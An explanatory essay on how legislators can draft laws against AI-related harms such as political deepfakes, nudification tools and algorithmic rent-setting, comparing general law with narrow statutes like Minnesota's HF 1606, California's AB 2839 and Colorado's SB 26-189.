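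Senator Amy Klobuchar, a sponsor of the NO FAKES bill, called for its passage in August 2025 after a deepfake showed her making vulgar remarks about an actress in a jeans advertisement. X had refused to remove the video. Her complaint was reasonable, since some viewers could have believed she said those things. But the video might also have counted as satire, and under the bill she would have made the first judgement about that when she reported it.

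Officials who want to suppress a video may not need an AI law. In February 2024, South Korean regulators granted a police request to block copies of a clip in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to confess to governing badly. Its maker had spliced it together from a real speech. The regulators used their older powers over online content, although the country's ban on election deepfakes had taken effect the month before.

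## How to draft for the harm and spare everyone else

South Korean regulators blocked the fake confession by President Yoon without needing an AI law, and laws much older than AI also cover many other harms involving it. Legislators can rely on those general laws or write new ones for AI. If they write new ones, the wording largely determines how many satirists, hobbyists and small businesses the law affects.

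### The case for relying on general law

Dickinson argues that the ordinary rules on fraud, defamation, negligence and defective products can handle most of the harm AI does. One of his examples is ChatGPT's false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. Defamation law applies whether or not a person composed the words, as long as someone published them and was at fault. A Georgia court applied it in 1983 to a phone book that printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI company could be liable in the same way if it designed its product badly, or if it learned of a false statement and did nothing to correct it.

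When a self-driving car crashes and nobody can find the fault in the software, courts can use a long-established approach to accidents that rarely happen unless someone was careless. They can presume that the manufacturer was at fault and require it to show otherwise.

Dickinson also doubts that legislators know enough to do better. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out that knowledge of people's circumstances is scattered among the people themselves. A ban on deepfake campaign advertisements might protect some voters from deception but also discourage a parody that would have changed other voters' minds. Dickinson says no one knows which effect is bigger, and a legislature that guesses wrong will find its law difficult to repeal. Early elevator laws included a Minnesota rule that operators needed a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and a New York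 rule that women couldn't operate elevators before 7 a.m.

He accepts that new technology sometimes requires new law, but thinks such changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

The argument about knowledge is less one-sided than he suggests. If nobody knows whether banning deepfake advertisements would do more good than harm, then nobody knows whether leaving them alone is better. General law can also have spillover. Because Judge Stein applied ordinary copyright law to ChatGPT's summaries, his reasoning could cover Wikipedia editors.

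### Where general law falls short

*Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) found that existing law already covers a great deal. For instance, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons, even if an algorithm made the decision. But insurance law has a gap. Insurers can't set prices by religion, yet most states let them use other data that predicts it. Most of these laws also prohibit only intentional discrimination, so an insurer might not be breaking the law if its model found such a pattern without anyone looking for it.

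Some harms arise only because many people use the same software. A landlord who raises the rent after reading his neighbours' advertisements is doing nothing illegal, and his tenants can look elsewhere. But if most landlords in a city follow one program's advice, tenants may have nowhere cheaper to go. Brennen and colleagues cite a Biden administration estimate that such programs cost tenants in the affected homes an average of $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Laws against price-fixing often require proof of an agreement, but the landlords may never have spoken to each other. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Jersey City have responded by banning or restricting software that sets rents using competitors' non-public data. These laws are fairly narrow, because a landlord can still read advertisements.

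General law is also slow, and state consumer protection laws usually allow action only after someone has suffered harm. A late remedy is tolerable when money can repair the damage, as it often can after a wrongly refused loan. It helps much less when a girl's classmates have already seen a fake nude of her, or when a candidate wins a defamation case a year after losing the election. Delay can hurt defendants too. Ross Intelligence had been closed for five years when an appeals court ruled on its use of Westlaw's headnotes.

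Legislators have a good reason to act if no current law forbids the harm, or if any remedy would come too late. They then have to decide whether the new law should name the tool or be technology-neutral. Dickinson prefers general rules partly because a law about one tool can leave people free to do nearly the same thing with another.

But neutral wording can be worse for people the law wasn't meant to reach. California's election deepfake law, AB 2839, covered hand-spliced photographs because it didn't mention AI, whereas Minnesota's nudification law, HF 1606, exempts tools that depend on the user's own skill. Neutral wording works best when legislators can define the harm precisely. If they can describe it only vaguely, naming the tool at least limits how many people have to worry about the law.

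### Why Minnesota's older law survived

In 2016 Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's login details to get into her online accounts, where he found a video of her having sex with another man. He sent it to 44 people and posted it online. A trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison under a Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The Minnesota Court of Appeals struck down the law as overbroad. It objected that the law didn't require intent to harm, and that people could be guilty if they didn't know the person shown hadn't consented but should have known.

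In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed that decision. The court refused to treat invasions of privacy as a new category of unprotected speech and accepted that the law restricted some protected speech. Its example was a woman who shares a nude photo that a man sent her after a date, even though he had asked her not to. The court still upheld the law because it passed strict scrutiny.

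The state had a compelling interest because the harm was serious and common. In a 2017 survey, one in eight people said someone had shared such images of them or threatened to. Employers had fired victims, and some victims had killed themselves.

The court also found the law narrow enough, for several reasons. It defined the images precisely and applied only to people who shared them intentionally. Its seven exemptions protected journalists, doctors and researchers, among others. It covered only private matters, and sharing an image was legal if the person shown had agreed. The judges told people to "simply ask permission," which they didn't think was much to expect.

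Booksellers, publishers and press photographers wanted the law to require an intent to harm, as the great majority of similar state laws do, according to Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas*. An intent requirement would have protected the woman in the court's example if she meant no harm. But it might also have protected a man who posted pictures of his ex-wife for money or to amuse his friends, so Minnesota had a good reason to leave it out.

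HF 1606, the 2026 law, lacks most of the features that saved the older one. The full text is in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*.

| | Law on private sexual images | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | Whoever owns, controls or advertises the tool |
| State of mind | Must share intentionally, and know or have reason to know there was no consent | None stated |
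| Consent of the person shown | Makes sharing legal | Makes no difference |
| Privacy | The person must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy | Not mentioned |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medicine, research and matters of public interest | One, for tools that require technical skill |
| Penalty | Criminal conviction | Up to $500,000 per use, plus lawsuits by the people shown |

Part of the difference is unavoidable. A man who shares a picture usually knows the woman in it and can ask her, while a company that runs an image editor can't ask everyone in its users' photos. The older law's privacy requirement would also make it a poor fit for a fake nude based on a public holiday photo. The ACLU of Minnesota, which often opposes limits on speech, supported HF 1606 and argued in *HF 1606* (2026) that penalties for the tools' owners would deter use of the tools.

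But legislators could have borrowed more from the older law by making a company liable only if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that people were using its tool to nudify others without consent, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates would still be illegal, but a virtual fitting room would be legal, and so would an image editor whose filters stop nearly every attempt. The drawback is that a woman nudified in one of the few attempts that got through couldn't sue the editor's owner, and she might never find out who had typed the request.

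The appeals court hearing xAI's case temporarily blocked HF 1606 at the start of October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If courts suspend a broad law, victims can be left with less protection than a narrow law that was upheld would give them.

### Choosing who and what the law covers

Defining the harm protects people only if the definition is specific. "Likely to harm a candidate's reputation" describes a great deal of political criticism, whereas anyone can tell whether a picture exposes an identifiable person's intimate parts. But a specific definition misses other harms. A law limited to fake nudity would not have helped the Maryland school principal whose voice someone cloned to make him sound racist.

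If a law on political fakes applies only to people who know the material is fake, it protects those who repost it because they believe it. Satirists know their work is fake, so the law also needs to require intent to make viewers believe it is real. Intent is hard to prove, and a propagandist can claim that he was joking. Legislators can cover people who deliberately avoid finding out the truth by adding reckless disregard as an alternative to knowledge, but this slightly increases the legal risk for careless reposters.

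Size thresholds can spare hobbyists and small firms. On January 1, 2027, California and Colorado will both start applying new rules to companies that use software to make important decisions about people, but with "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules apply only to businesses covered by its privacy law, which leaves out most small ones. Colorado's apply to anyone doing business in the state who develops or uses a covered system, so a bakery with six employees could have to comply if it uses AI to rank job applicants. Those applicants get more protection than they would in California, where a small employer can use the same software to reject people without owing them an explanation under these rules.

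A threshold based on volume may be fairer when the harm comes from scale. If a limit on scraping started at a million pages a day, it would not affect a reporter collecting 5,000. A large company might try to stay below the limit by dividing the work among several contractors.

Colorado's law also shows why a broad definition needs exclusions for simple software. In 2024 the state passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law, but replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, before the original took effect. The new law covers decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. If software materially influences such a decision, the company has to tell the person. If the decision goes against them, the company has to explain why within 30 days and let them correct wrong data or, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review.

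Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the technology it regulates as anything that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. That definition alone would cover a bank clerk who uses a calculator to work out what share of an applicant's income goes to debt. The law therefore excludes calculators by name, along with databases, firewalls and other routine tools. The exclusion for spreadsheets is narrower, covering those that don't use machine learning, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

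Suppose a manager scores 200 job applicants in a spreadsheet, with a formula that deducts ten points for a gap in employment. SB 26-189 would not require him to give them notice or an explanation. It probably would if an AI feature in the same spreadsheet produced the scores. A mother who had taken three years off to raise her children could lose the job either way. Discrimination law might help her in both cases, but if the manager used the formula, she might never learn why she was rejected. Exclusions for ordinary software like spreadsheets need regular updating, because software companies keep adding AI to familiar programs.

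Exempting satire without requiring a label would let comedians keep their jokes intact, but it would also help someone who posts a serious fake and calls it satire only when people complain. A judge can consider the caption, the rest of the account and how absurd the video is, but many viewers will see a copy without the caption or the account.

Research exceptions are easier to justify. HF 1606 has none, so a university team could break the law by using a nudification tool on photos of consenting volunteers to train software that detects such fakes. An exception could require researchers to store the images securely, much as the EU's research exception does for copies of online material. A company might use a friendly university to avoid the rules. The right exception for archives depends on the material. Historians will want to see the political deepfakes that circulated before an election,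 but an archive has no good reason to show the public a fake nude of a private person.

### Reports, lawsuits and expiry dates

Penalties for false reports can prevent many wrongful removals. Suppose a platform receives 10 genuine reports and 990 lies, and removes every reported image without checking. If a penalty deterred 90% of the lies, the platform would wrongly remove 99 images instead of 990. If the penalty also scared off two real victims, two unlawful images would stay up. These figures are invented, but any penalty involves this kind of trade-off. A reporting form can scare off fewer victims by stating clearly that honest mistakes carry no penalty.

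The Take It Down Act could allow counter-notices without letting abusers put images straight back online, if it kept each image offline until someone independent had reviewed the dispute. A photographer who had done nothing wrong would have to wait but could still get the image restored.

Limiting who can sue would have fixed much of what was wrong with AB 2839, which let anyone who saw a video sue its maker. If only the person shown could sue, a satirist wouldn't have to worry about lawsuits from a candidate's offended supporters. Nobody appears in a false notice about a polling place, so for those notices the law would have to let election officials or affected voters sue.

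Colorado goes further and lets only its attorney general enforce SB 26-189. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A small business that makes an honest mistake is therefore fairly safe, but a rejected job applicant can't sue under the law, even if the attorney general has other priorities.

The state has also said that the attorney general will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind future decisions. The Chamber represents businesses that would like weaker rules, but it is right about this. If legislators want to punish only deliberate violations, they should write that into the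 statute, especially when the law covers speech and a later attorney general may dislike the speaker.

Even a good exemption may not help someone who can't afford to argue for it. Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let people sued over speech on public issues ask for an early ruling. The plaintiff typically has to show that the case has merit, often before the defendant must hand over documents, and must pay the defendant's legal fees if the case fails that test. Judge Breyer relied partly on California's version when he dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, though the case still took eight months. These state laws don't apply to federal claims, so the NO FAKES bill would need its own version. But the victim of a malicious fake might then need evidence of the maker's intent before she could demand the messages that would prove it.

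An expiry date makes legislators look at a law again, which would address Dickinson's concern that bad guesses stay on the books for decades. It also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the law, and victims could lose their protection because the legislature was deadlocked. A review is of little use without data. If Congress put an expiry date on the Take It Down Act, it would learn little about wrongful removals unless it also required platforms to count them. In SB 26-189, the 60-day period for fixing violations expires on January 1, 2030, but businesses' duties continue after that date.

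### Redrafting an election deepfake ban

A simplified version of AB 2839's main ban would read:

> No one may knowingly distribute digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for genuine, if it falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something and is likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning.

A much narrower ban would cover only lies about voting:

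> No one may distribute a statement about when, where or how to vote if they know it is false and intend voters to rely on it.

| Material | Broad ban | Narrow ban |
|---|---|---|
| A parody in which an AI copy of a candidate's voice insults her own voters | Covered, if people could think it was real | Not covered |
| A real speech from which someone has cut the word "not" by hand | Covered | Not covered |
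| A printed notice giving the wrong address for a polling place | Not covered | Covered |
| An AI recording of a candidate confessing to taking a bribe | Covered | Not covered |

The narrow ban allows the parody even if it is completely realistic and has no label, so nobody has to decide whether it is funny or whether it lost the candidate votes. The ban also allows the hand-edited speech, which is less welcome because it protects someone who deliberately reverses what a candidate said as well as someone who shortens a long answer for a social media post.

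The narrow ban works better against the polling-place notice, which could stop people from voting even if it shows no candidate. AB 2839's separate rule on false pictures of polling places might miss a plain printed notice with the wrong address, because such a notice wouldn't necessarily undermine confidence in the result.

The narrow ban would also have a better chance in court. In a footnote to *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Intent matters because a comedian who jokes that the other party votes on Wednesday also makes a false statement about when to vote, but without meaning to mislead anyone.

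A narrow ban on deceiving voters about how to vote would fill a gap in the law. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Federal prosecutors charged him under a civil rights law from 1870, and a jury convicted him in 2023. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because the law required a conspiracy and prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined one. The narrow ban would apply to a person acting alone, with or without AI, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the person meant voters to believe the claim.

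The drawback of the narrow ban is that it would not stop fabricated confessions. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of one of the two main parties, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, but a similar fake could decide a closer election.

It would also allow images like those Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared in 2023, which appeared to show Donald Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the public health official. Stewart and Littau report in *The Right to Lie with AI?* that the campaign mixed these with real photographs and didn't disclose that they were fake. They think most state restrictions on political deepfakes face serious First Amendment problems, and they prefer watermarks from AI companies and labels from online services.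 Those measures would help with some fakes but wouldn't stop a person determined to evade them.

A legislature could add a second rule for the fake confession that lets only the candidate sue, and only over a recording that the defendant knew was fake and meant people to take for real. A judge would have to rule within a day or two, and could order a correction instead of a removal. The rule would also cover the deliberately reversed speech, and most satirists would have a good defence.

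People sued over their videos would still have to defend themselves in the last days of a campaign, when those videos matter most. The judge would also have to be right about whether a recording was fake. A candidate who really had taken a bribe could claim that a genuine recording was a deepfake and ask the court to order a correction before anyone had time to prove it was real.
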